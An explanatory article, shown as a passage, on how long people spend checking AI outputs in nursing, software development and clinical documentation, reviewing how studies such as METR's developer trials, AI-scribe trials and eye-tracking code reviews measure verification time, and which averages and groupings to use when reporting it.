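# How Long People Take to Check AI Outputs, and Whether Familiarity Makes It Faster

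## What checking an AI output involves

Checking time, or verification time, is the working time a person spends deciding whether an AI output is fit to use. AI systems now draft letters, write software, summarise medical records and raise alarms at the bedside, and in many of these jobs a person must approve the result before anyone acts on it. The time spent checking counts against any time the system saves. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, encountered this problem decades before chatbots, in control rooms and with early medical expert systems.

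When a system that monitors vital signs alerts a nurse that a patient is deteriorating, she has to decide whether to believe it. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* sets out the steps for children on a risky cancer treatment. The nurse first checks the signal, since an odd reading may come from poor contact, movement, anxiety or a failing device. She then repeats the vital signs, looks up when the patient last had sedatives or fever medicine, and sees whether several signs are changing together. If she is watching twenty patients at night, a mistake could either take her away from the other nineteen unnecessarily or delay care for a sick patient, and another alert may arrive while she is checking.

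### The parts of an assisted task

A task done with an AI system has up to six parts. The nurse skips two of them because her system runs unprompted.

| Part | Nurse with an alert | Programmer with a coding agent | Checking time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | None | Describes the change she wants | No |
| Waiting | None | Agent works for forty minutes | No |
| Reading | Takes in the message | Reads the new code | Only where it serves the verdict |
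| Checking against sources | Inspects the sensor, repeats vital signs | Runs tests, compares code with the specification | Yes |
| Deciding | Believes or dismisses the message | Accepts or rejects the change | Yes |
| Repairing | Corrects a false entry in the chart | Fixes the fault or has the agent redo the work | No, this is repair time |

The total time a task takes with AI doesn't show how much of it was spent checking. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, describes a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19 percent slower, and attributes this largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Of those four, only reviewing is checking. A faster model would shorten the waiting and a more reliable one would reduce the correcting, but the reviewing could still take as long as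 before.

The sources people use to check an AI output depend on the job. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists cross-referencing external material, consulting subject experts and looking up cited references. In interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described using the AI system to produce work, then switching to a search engine to establish facts. One sales and marketing lead still had to do "research to get the reference points to defend what it has outputted".

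### Which minutes count

Under this definition, an activity counts as checking only if it helps the person decide whether the output is sound. If they would still do it with an output guaranteed to be sound, it is not checking. A manager would have to read even a guaranteed report to use it, so an ordinary reading does not count, but going back over a suspicious paragraph does. Changing the tone of a correct letter to make it sound like its sender is editing for style. Time saved is a separate measure that compares the whole assisted workflow, including checking and repair, with doing the same job without AI. It is the reduction in working time as a share of the unaided time.

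Repair starts once the person has found a fault. If she looks again to see whether the correction worked, she is checking, and she can alternate between checking and repair several times on one bad output.

Time spent watching for outputs needs a separate rule from time spent checking them. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk, typically while the system runs. That covers both a clerk who approves every letter and an operator who monitors a screen all night. The operator is working and has to be paid, but has nothing to check until an output appears. Organisations combine watching and checking. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) reports three recurring arrangements: users verify what the AI recommends; people do the core work and the AI contributes at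 set checkpoints; or the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. In the third arrangement, people do most of their checking at the gates and spend the rest of the shift watching.

### Three hard cases

Checking time includes only the minutes a person wouldn't have spent anyway. For example, a doctor might open a patient's full record to check an AI summary of the patient's history. If she spends nine minutes in the record but would have spent six there anyway to look up a dose, checking took three minutes. Similarly, if a nurse checks an AI output by taking a patient's 2:30 measurements twenty minutes early and skips them later, most of that work was due anyway. In practice, care and checking can be hard to separate, because one look at a patient or a chart often serves both.

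The programmer in the table answers email while her agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) runs for forty minutes. This delays the result, but she does no work on it during that time. Checking time begins when she turns to the new code. It includes the minute or two she needs to remember what she asked for, because she could have accepted the change unread if it were guaranteed to be correct. If she interrupts her email every ten minutes to see whether the agent has gone wrong, that time counts too, because she is judging partial output.

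When a worker checks an output quickly and misses an error, a colleague may have to spend time on it later, and the first worker's log won't include that time. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, report such a case from an online discussion among clinicians. A clinician in inpatient rehabilitation had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the drugs that doctors had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug, or say whether the patient had ever had a seizure, so whoever took over the patient had to work out the reasoning.

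Office workers use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but is flawed. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a September 2025 survey by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab in which 40 percent of 1,150 US employees had received workslop in the previous month. The figure is imprecise because it relies on recipients' own judgements of their colleagues' work. *AI Debt* compares workslop to a loan that one person takes out and another often repays, and recommends measuring the whole workflow, not just the individual user's savings. The checking time for each output is therefore the total number of minutes spent by everyone who has to judge it. If a colleague discovers a problem a week later, their work counts as checking until they know what is wrong, and as repair after that.

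### Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

How much checking achieves depends on two quantities. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that, before checking, contain a fault that matters. The detection rate is the share of those faulty outputs that the checker catches. A fault that remains when the output is used is an escaped error.

Suppose a hospital's AI system writes 1,000 summaries with an error rate of 10 percent, and doctors catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. Then 100 summaries are faulty, the doctors stop 80, and 20 go out. In general,

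share of outputs with an escaped error = error rate × (1 − detection rate),

which here is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent. Halving the error rate would halve the escapes, and so would halving the share of faults that the doctors miss.

However, a high detection rate doesn't prove skill, because someone who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100 percent. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), an article on how people and decision-making machines work together, David Woods used a distinction from signal detection theory that deals with this problem. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The nurse can catch more true deteriorations by believing more messages, but she will also make more wasted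 trips. To catch more without the extra trips, she needs better sensitivity, which may well take longer at each bedside.

### Why checking has no natural end

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (The Conversation, November 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, gives the most direct account of why checking is hard to finish. She uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy it takes to determine whether an AI response is accurate and appropriate. People who are making something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough, but checkers have no such signal. They must choose what to look at and how, without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like.

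Assuming the hospital's doctors never reject a sound summary, 920 summaries look clean after one pass, and 20 of those, about 2.2 percent, are faulty. An equally good, independent second pass leaves 4 faulty ones among 904, or 0.4 percent. A third leaves roughly one. Each pass takes about as long as the one before but removes fewer faults, and the remainder never reaches zero. A tired doctor rereading her own work will do worse, since she is likely to miss the same things twice. The checker therefore has to decide when to stop by weighing a few more minutes of checking against the harm an escaped error would do. Two competent people can weigh these differently and record very different checking times for the same page.

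Feigh adds two reasons people stop checking early. The first is that rare problems are easy to assume absent, which is why airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. The second is weak motivation, since writing produces visible progress but an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. An executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI told Feigh that she had caught enough problems to make checking part of her routine.

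### Responsibility without authority

Woods had described the problem behind this burden four decades earlier, while working at Westinghouse. He imagined a computer system that acts as a consultant, like those engineers were then building. The user gives it data, it offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides that solution. The designers judge the system by whether its solutions are usually correct, but the user, who is responsible for the outcome, must catch the ones that are wrong.

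In principle the user also has the authority to overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was real. He thought that people who could only accept or reject an output would end up at one of two extremes. Some would always reject it, finding or creating grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences of being wrong when the computer was right would be too serious for them. He called this the responsibility/authority double bind, and contrasted it with referral to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the decision and responsibility for it. At either extreme the user's verdict no longer depends on the output, so a short checking time can mean that the user has more or less stopped checking.

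*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports an early 2025 survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. About 27 percent tended to over-trust AI alerts, believing that the AI errs less often than it does, while 32 percent resisted them and 41 percent fell in between. The survey measured attitudes and intentions, and the nurses may behave differently at work. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups in which 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul, most of whom rarely used AI, discussed scenarios. One said that if a nurse follows a recommendation without questioning it and the patient comes to harm, "the fault is ours".

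Woods considered an obvious way to check an answer, which is to solve the problem oneself and compare. This is a real check, but it takes as long as doing the work unaided, so the machine saves no time.

### From writing to checking

Clinicians who use AI to write notes say their effort has moved from composing to checking. Atiku and colleagues collected these accounts from 64 public Reddit threads posted between 2021 and April 2026, and only four of those threads support the findings on AI drafting. The accounts show what the work can be like, but not how common it is. One physician gave up on AI scribes, programs that draft the clinical note, because every note still needed review and editing, and because writing the note had been the time to organise and check one's own thinking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues more generally that people who typed a document themselves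 could verify it at once because they understood every choice in it; the reader of a generated draft must work those choices out.

Others found the tool worthwhile even with the checking. One clinician always read the generated summary of a patient's record, checked the consultation details and added what was missing, and still thought the tool had at least halved the time. Several participants in that thread valued links from each statement to the note behind it because they reduced searching, although the links couldn't help them find reasoning that nobody had written down.

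That gap led Atiku and colleagues to the idea of "oversight asymmetry", where a particular person must verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so properly. They tested the idea against the discharge of newborns from hospital because much of what matters in that decision is not in the record, though they did not observe any AI use there. In one thread, a parent recalled a physician proposing to remove a baby's feeding tube and the nurses successfully arguing for one more day. An AI summary based on the notes might give the correct removal date but leave out the reason for the delay. The doctor checking the summary would have to find those nurses and ask them for the reason.

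## How checking time is measured

Researchers have timed work with AI in six ways: with observers, software logs, eye trackers, reading-speed calculations, self-reports and labelled screen recordings. Most timed something broader than checking, such as all documentation or all programming. Checking itself can be hard to time. If a doctor has to find the nurses and ask about a feeding tube, the health record's log records no activity while she is out on the ward. An observer with a stopwatch could time the whole errand, but couldn't tell how much of it she would have done anyway.

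### Observers

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) put trained observers in the consulting rooms of nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital. Each clinician worked one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without, and the same observer sat in on both. Over 169 consultations, the observers recorded how long the clinician interacted with the computer before, during and straight after each visit. The mean was 5.3 minutes without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it.

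The 4.5 minutes include checking the draft, editing it, copying it into the health record by hand and waiting 10 to 30 seconds for the scribe to produce it. The observers did not time these separately, so the time spent on checking alone is unknown. Because they were being observed, clinicians also had to finish their notes during or right after the consultation, even if they normally check them in the evening.

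Observers also can't follow people everywhere. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a single observer stayed out of patients' rooms for privacy, and the researchers counted all the time physicians spent in those rooms as direct patient care. Under that rule, time spent there repeating a patient's vital signs because of a doubtful alert would count as patient care rather than checking.

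### Software and health-record logs

Logs are easy to collect and cover everyone who uses a system. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) uses them to study a tool on the job site Freelancer.com that writes a cover letter at one click. It measures editing time as the time between that click and the submission of the application. Applicants submitted over 75 percent of the letters within a minute and took five minutes or more to submit about 5 percent. The mean was 1.18 minutes.

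The gap between the two clicks includes everything the worker did in that time, such as reading, rewriting and answering the phone. A worker who submitted after forty seconds may have read the letter carefully or not at all. Cui and colleagues dropped gaps of an hour or more from their analysis of editing times, which removes letters that people left open over lunch. But a letter left open for fifty minutes still counts as fifty minutes of editing.

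A shorter cut-off can also miscount working time. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) logged the time 13 climate scientists spent writing a report on Atlantic Ocean currents with an AI assistant. With a 15-minute inactivity timeout, the total was 46 hours and 33 minutes. The log could include a ten-minute coffee break but miss most of an hour spent proofreading a printed section. Buck and colleagues acknowledge both errors. The implied speedup of two to four times compares the logged total with the participants' guess that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

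Checking time is especially easy to miss this way because much of checking is reading, which doesn't move the mouse. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, an observer watched clinicians' screens remotely and applied a special rule to any pause in screen activity longer than three seconds. That threshold is 300 times shorter than the climate scientists' timeout, and a careful reader could exceed it on almost every paragraph.

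Health-record logs can overstate or understate how long a task takes. Tan and colleagues note that many studies count the time a note window is open, which overstates the work of a clinician who leaves it open while doing something else. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* describes the opposite error in emergency departments, where physicians spend time on urgent care and procedures without using the record. This undercount matters if people change how they check as they gain experience. A doctor who learns to settle doubts at the bedside instead of searching the chart will look faster in the log even if she takes just as long.

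### Eye tracking

An eye tracker can show how long a reader looked at the AI's part of a document. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files while a tracker recorded their fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so any average difference came from the label, not the code.

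Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on one 25-line passage, and raised the time on a six-line passage from 15 seconds to about 20. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, the study's measure of thoroughness, did not change.

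Fixation time covers only part of a review, because the tracker was on the main screen and participants wrote their comments on a second one. They also had no tests to run, which would be a large part of checking in most programming jobs. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra 15 seconds improved the reviews.

### Times calculated from reading speed

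Some published checking times involve no timing at all. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, studied 248 patient visits at a Melbourne hospital for which doctors used an AI scribe. They counted 44,589 words in the drafts and divided by 238 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed. The result is 3.1 hours of reading, or about 45 seconds per note. (The abstract has 44,489 words, which makes no practical difference.)

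Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated the other parts in the same way. Typing the final notes from scratch at 52 words a minute would take 17.4 hours. Using the scribe would take 10.3 hours (0.7 waiting, 3.1 reading and 6.5 editing), a saving of 7.1 hours. As they say, these times are modelled, and the speeds come from the general population. A doctor comparing a draft with what the patient said, or looking up a dose, will read more slowly. At half the reading speed, the saving falls to about 4 hours.

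Calculating checking time from word count alone cannot show whether familiarity makes checking faster. If the first note a doctor checks and the five-hundredth are the same length, the calculated time is the same for both, whether she reads every line or none.

### Self-report

Researchers ask workers how long a task took and how much time the AI saved. To answer the second question, workers have to imagine doing the same task without the AI.

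*Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Although 86 percent were satisfied with it, around 60 percent reported saving less than an hour, so people's estimates of time saved don't simply reflect how much they like a tool. In *Knowledge Activation* (2026), 40 active users of a set of coding aids reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The researchers multiplied this by all 238 installations and a 48-week year to get a total of about 29,700 hours a year, but they warn that they had not verified whether the other users saved as much.

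*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds that the highest gains are self-reported or vendor-reported and the lowest effects are independently measured, with roughly seventy percentage points between the extremes. The studies also differ in their tasks and developers, so self-report can't account for the whole gap. A better test is to time people and ask for their own estimates in the same study.

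### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Frey cites this trial for its 19 percent slowdown. The researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their own open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code.

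Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer usually reviewed the finished work, and the original developer made any changes the reviewer wanted. Developers reported how long they had actively worked before and after this review, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

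The forecasts helped the researchers allow for the fact that some tasks were harder than others. They estimated

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. It came out at 19 percent more time with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the cut was 20 percent. Experts who forecast the result from a description of the study were further off, predicting cuts of 39 percent (economics) and 38 percent (machine learning).

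The slowdown is calculated from times that the developers reported, which the researchers checked against the length of the screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the reported times gave a slowdown of 24 percent and the recordings gave 25 percent. So the developers knew quite well how long a task had taken, even though they misjudged how long it would have taken the other way. A firm can therefore trust times that staff write down after each task more than a survey about hours saved.

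The recordings also show what the developers were doing. People with programming experience labelled 143 hours of video using 27 categories of activity, at a resolution of about ten seconds. The researchers then dropped recordings with broken video or cheating, and those whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20 percent. Of the 74 recordings left, which total 84 hours, 44 were of AI tasks. In those 44, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. In a two-hour task, that would be about eleven minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and five minutes of waiting.

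The 9 percent figure only approximates checking time. It combines the labellers' category for reading what the AI had produced with their category for cleaning up code that the developer had kept, and cleaning up is repair. It also leaves out some checking, because running tests had its own categories, even when the developer was testing the AI's code. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 9 percent.

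The sample of recordings may also be skewed. Labellers started with the shorter recordings, and developers often did not record small changes after a review. In about one in six of the AI recordings, the developer used no AI, which probably lowers the average. Still, the recordings are much more informative than a total time. For example, they show that developers on AI tasks spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a somewhat larger share idle.

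Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and used the tools of early 2025. They found no clear improvement over the developers' first 50 hours of using Cursor.

### The February 2026 update

The experiment became harder to repeat as the tools improved. METR (2026) started a second one in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The estimates moved towards a speedup. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

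METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

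Agents caused another problem, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. If a programmer spends an hour switching between two agents and logs an hour for each task, she has recorded two hours of work in one. To divide the hour between the tasks instead, she would have to remember dozens of switches. Timing the person instead of the task solves this, because each minute counts only once, but it takes much more effort than writing down when a task starts and finishes.

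### Random assignment and repeated measures

Without random assignment, the tasks that people do with AI may differ from those they do without it, and the outputs they check carefully may differ from those they check less carefully. Cui and colleagues found that an extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, against an average chance of 0.44 percent. But workers may spend longer on letters for jobs that suit them, and the researchers say the result is not causal. In Singapore, the clinicians chose which session to do with the scribe. They were supposed to pick two similar clinics, but random assignment would have been safer.

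It also helps to have each person work under both conditions, because people differ so much. Seven of the nine Singapore clinicians spent 8 to 35 percent less time on documentation with the scribe, and the other two saved no time. If one group had used the scribe and another had not, differences between the groups could easily have hidden a saving of 0.8 minutes. But when each person does both, the order can affect the results, because people tire or carry habits over. Khojah and colleagues addressed this by rotating their files through eight orders. METR's developers chose their own order, and the researchers could not rule out some bias from that.

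Nobody can do the same task twice as if for the first time, so each of METR's tasks has a time with AI or a time without it, but not both. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's public data, shows that without both times, the average slowdown is compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3 percent of the tasks or as many as 82 percent.

### Which average to use

Checking times are usually lopsided, with many short checks and a few very long ones. Suppose a doctor checks ten notes. Nine take a minute each, and the tenth, where a dose looks wrong, takes 31 minutes. The median is one minute and the mean is four. The median describes her typical note, but the mean is the right figure for costs and staffing, because a hospital that planned her day with the median would allow ten minutes for forty minutes of work.

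Two conditions can be compared by averaging the time ratios for each task or by taking the ratio of mean times, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 70. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.7, which average 1.1, so AI appears to make work 10 percent slower. But total time falls from 110 minutes to 85, a saving of 23 percent. The results differ because the average of ratios weights tasks equally, while the ratio of means weights minutes equally. Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers want to know total hours. It also matches the earlier definition of time saved.

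METR's regression on log time estimates the geometric mean ratio, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. In the example, it is about 1.02. Lijo calculated the geometric mean ratio and the ratio of means from the 246 tasks, with and without adjusting for forecast difficulty.

| Extra time with AI, METR's 2025 data | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% | 23% |
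| Ratio of means | 24% | 34% |

The unadjusted figures are higher because, by chance, the AI tasks were somewhat harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. The 19 and 24 percent figures differ because times on the AI tasks were more spread out, and the longest times add a lot to the total but count for less on a log scale. Both figures are correct: 19 percent is the average increase in time per task, measured on a log scale, and 24 percent is the increase in total hours.

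### Grouping by worker

Timing one doctor on twenty notes is less informative than timing twenty doctors on one note each, because a slow reader is slow every time. Analyses that ignore this usually understate the uncertainty in applying the results to other people. Lijo simulated a study with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, in which the effect of AI varied from worker to worker. Treating the tasks as independent produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only 88 percent of the time. A method that leaves out one worker at a time and allows for the small number of workers raised this to 95 percent. Applied to METR's trial, the same method widens the interval for the 19 percent slowdown, which then runs from just below zero to 42 percent.

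Grouping consultations by clinician can also lower the p-value. In the Singapore study, a simple comparison of all consultations gave a p-value of 0.07 for the drop in documentation time. When Tan and colleagues accounted for each clinician's usual speed, it was 0.04. Neither value deserves much weight with nine clinicians, but the choice of analysis can decide whether a paper reports a significant effect.

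### A minimal protocol

Lijo ends with a ten-point checklist for reporting time saved. Together with lessons from the other studies, the checklist suggests a fairly simple procedure that a hospital could use for AI-drafted discharge summaries, or a firm for reports or code.

1. Write down in advance what counts as an output and a fault, and how you will analyse the results. Start the checking clock when the person turns to the output and stop it when they accept or reject it. Put repairs on a separate clock.
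2. Ask staff to list their tasks and estimate the unaided time for each. Then flip a coin for each task to decide whether they may use AI. Everyone should work both ways. Keep count of tasks that people hold back or leave unfinished, and if there are many, try a shorter trial with set tasks.
3. Give each person one timer with buttons for checking, repairing and other work, so that no minute counts towards two tasks. Collect the software's own time stamps as a cross-check.
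4. Observe or record a random sample of sessions, including long ones and any work away from the screen, to find out how accurate the timers are.
5. Have someone audit the finished work without knowing which tasks involved AI, because a short checking time can also mean a missed fault.
6. Report the mean checking time per output, along with the median and the slowest tenth. Calculate time saved as a ratio of means, and group the results by worker.
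7. With each checking time, store the system's version and the number of its outputs that the person has already checked. Without these, nobody will be able to tell later whether people got faster with practice or the system changed.

A single department is unlikely to measure time saved very precisely. Lijo estimates that METR's trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent effect would take about 1,350 tasks and, if the number of developers grew in proportion, nearly 90 developers.

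The mean checking time is easier to measure because it comes mostly from the AI tasks. The hospital or firm can still use the unaided tasks to estimate how long people would have spent on the same sources anyway, and subtract that time.

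## How long checking takes in offices, software and medicine

Published times range from three seconds for an ultrasound image to 109 minutes for a finished piece of office work. The longer figure is the average review time in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Very few of these times cover checking alone, so two figures for the same kind of output can differ widely and both be correct.

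### Code suggestions

In 2022, GitHub Copilot mainly completed code as people typed. Whenever a programmer paused, it showed a short suggestion in grey, which they could accept with one key. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using Copilot on set tasks of up to 20 minutes. Right afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities.

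Programmers using Copilot spent an average of 22.4 percent of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second, at 14 percent. Sessions averaged about 12 minutes, so verifying took roughly 2.7 minutes. Copilot showed each person about 49 suggestions per session, so they spent an average of a little over three seconds verifying each one.

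The true share was probably higher, because each segment could have only one label. If a programmer checked a suggestion and then began to type, the whole segment counted as typing. Running and debugging code had a separate label, even when Copilot had written the code. In 61 segments, programmers accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it and planned to check it later, sometimes because it made no sense until the next lines arrived. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18 percent of those they had verified first. A log that ends when a suggestion is accepted would leave out this later work.

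Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study can't show whether those 2.7 minutes were worth spending.

### Agent-written code

Coding agents produce whole changes, often across several files, which the checker has to understand as a unit. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), a user study of such agents, measured more than 12 minutes of user effort on average, including both working out what the agent had done and writing the next instruction. The study's design did not allow the researchers to separate the two. They suspect that verification is a bigger burden with agents than the 22.4 percent found for Copilot. METR's figure of 9 percent for reviewing and cleaning up AI output is lower, but it comes from much longer tasks and leaves out testing.

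The large 2026 studies of agent-written code record reviews and the hours between events, but not how long people spend reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, output per engineer had nearly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers came to cover more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

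*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research that found developers ordinarily spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on code review, which is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. At the same pace, twice as many reviews would take eight to twelve hours. If the reviewers instead kept to their old hours, each pull request got half as much time, even though the added ones were larger. The company's records don't show which happened.

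Elapsed time is a poor substitute for reading time because it includes time when nobody is reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Their median review latency rose from 3.9 hours early on to 13.5 hours later, even though they were approving more. The study suggests that backlogs, low priority or changes in when pull requests arrived could explain the delay.

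Merge times can also make checking look faster than it is, because a change that nobody reads can be merged at once. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. But in May 2025, 34 percent of the projects that received agents' pull requests merged all of them without review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to 13 percent.

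Some evidence suggests that agent-written code takes more work to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds faster merging, but pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from humans. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Neither result can be converted into review time, because a comment or a round of discussion may take one minute or thirty.

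The eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on reading speed. Its participants looked at a 25-line passage of code for about 40 seconds when it was labelled as AI-written, or 1.6 seconds per line. At that pace, a 500-line change would take about 13 minutes to read once, before any testing. This estimate is rough because people, not AI, had written the code, and the files were short.

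*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. More than half found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and about half had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only 56 percent said they inspected the diffs, which show the lines that have changed. At the company studied in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents named verification as a drawback of using agents, and some said that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent saved.

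### Patient messages

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 short replies to patients by 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted an answer to each patient's message. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, then chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

The time, measured from the hospital's audit logs, has two parts. The first runs from when the clinician last opened the message to when she started her reply, and the second from then until she sent it. The table gives medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

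| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least 10% of its text kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who used the draft took 19 seconds longer to start writing but spent 14 seconds less on the writing itself. The four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. An earlier study of 52 primary care physicians also found that reading took longer and that reply time did not change significantly.

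The 19 seconds is one of the few published figures close to pure checking time, but it is probably too low. Clinicians who chose a blank reply had also seen the draft, and may have spent some of their 34 seconds rejecting it. Those who used the draft also seem to have kept checking after they started the reply. They took 55 seconds to start on long drafts (median 100 words) and 56 seconds to start on short ones (34 words). Reading the longer drafts should have added about 17 seconds at 238 words a minute, the speed assumed in the Melbourne scribe study. The writing phase lasted 145 seconds for long drafts and 43 for short ones, so clinicians may have done much of their reading then.

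The researchers excluded replies that clinicians took more than ten minutes to start or more than six minutes to write. Each limit removed about 4 percent of replies. This was meant to remove interruptions, but it may also have removed the slowest checks, such as those that required a search through the patient's chart. Clinicians also chose when to use the draft, so the messages they answered from scratch may have differed from those they answered with a draft. Replies based on drafts were longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34 for those written from scratch.

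In a third of all replies, the clinician started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it. Some may have clicked on it by mistake, but the others spent time reading a draft they barely used.

### Clinical notes

Most studies of AI scribes report logged time in notes, which combines checking and writing. Suppose a doctor used to type for four minutes, and now spends two and a half minutes reading a draft and one minute correcting it. Her time in notes falls by only 30 seconds, although she now spends most of it reading instead of typing.

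The strongest evidence comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and assigned each physician to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Relative to the usual-care group, time spent in notes fell 9.5 percent with Nabla (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent) and 1.7 percent with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance.

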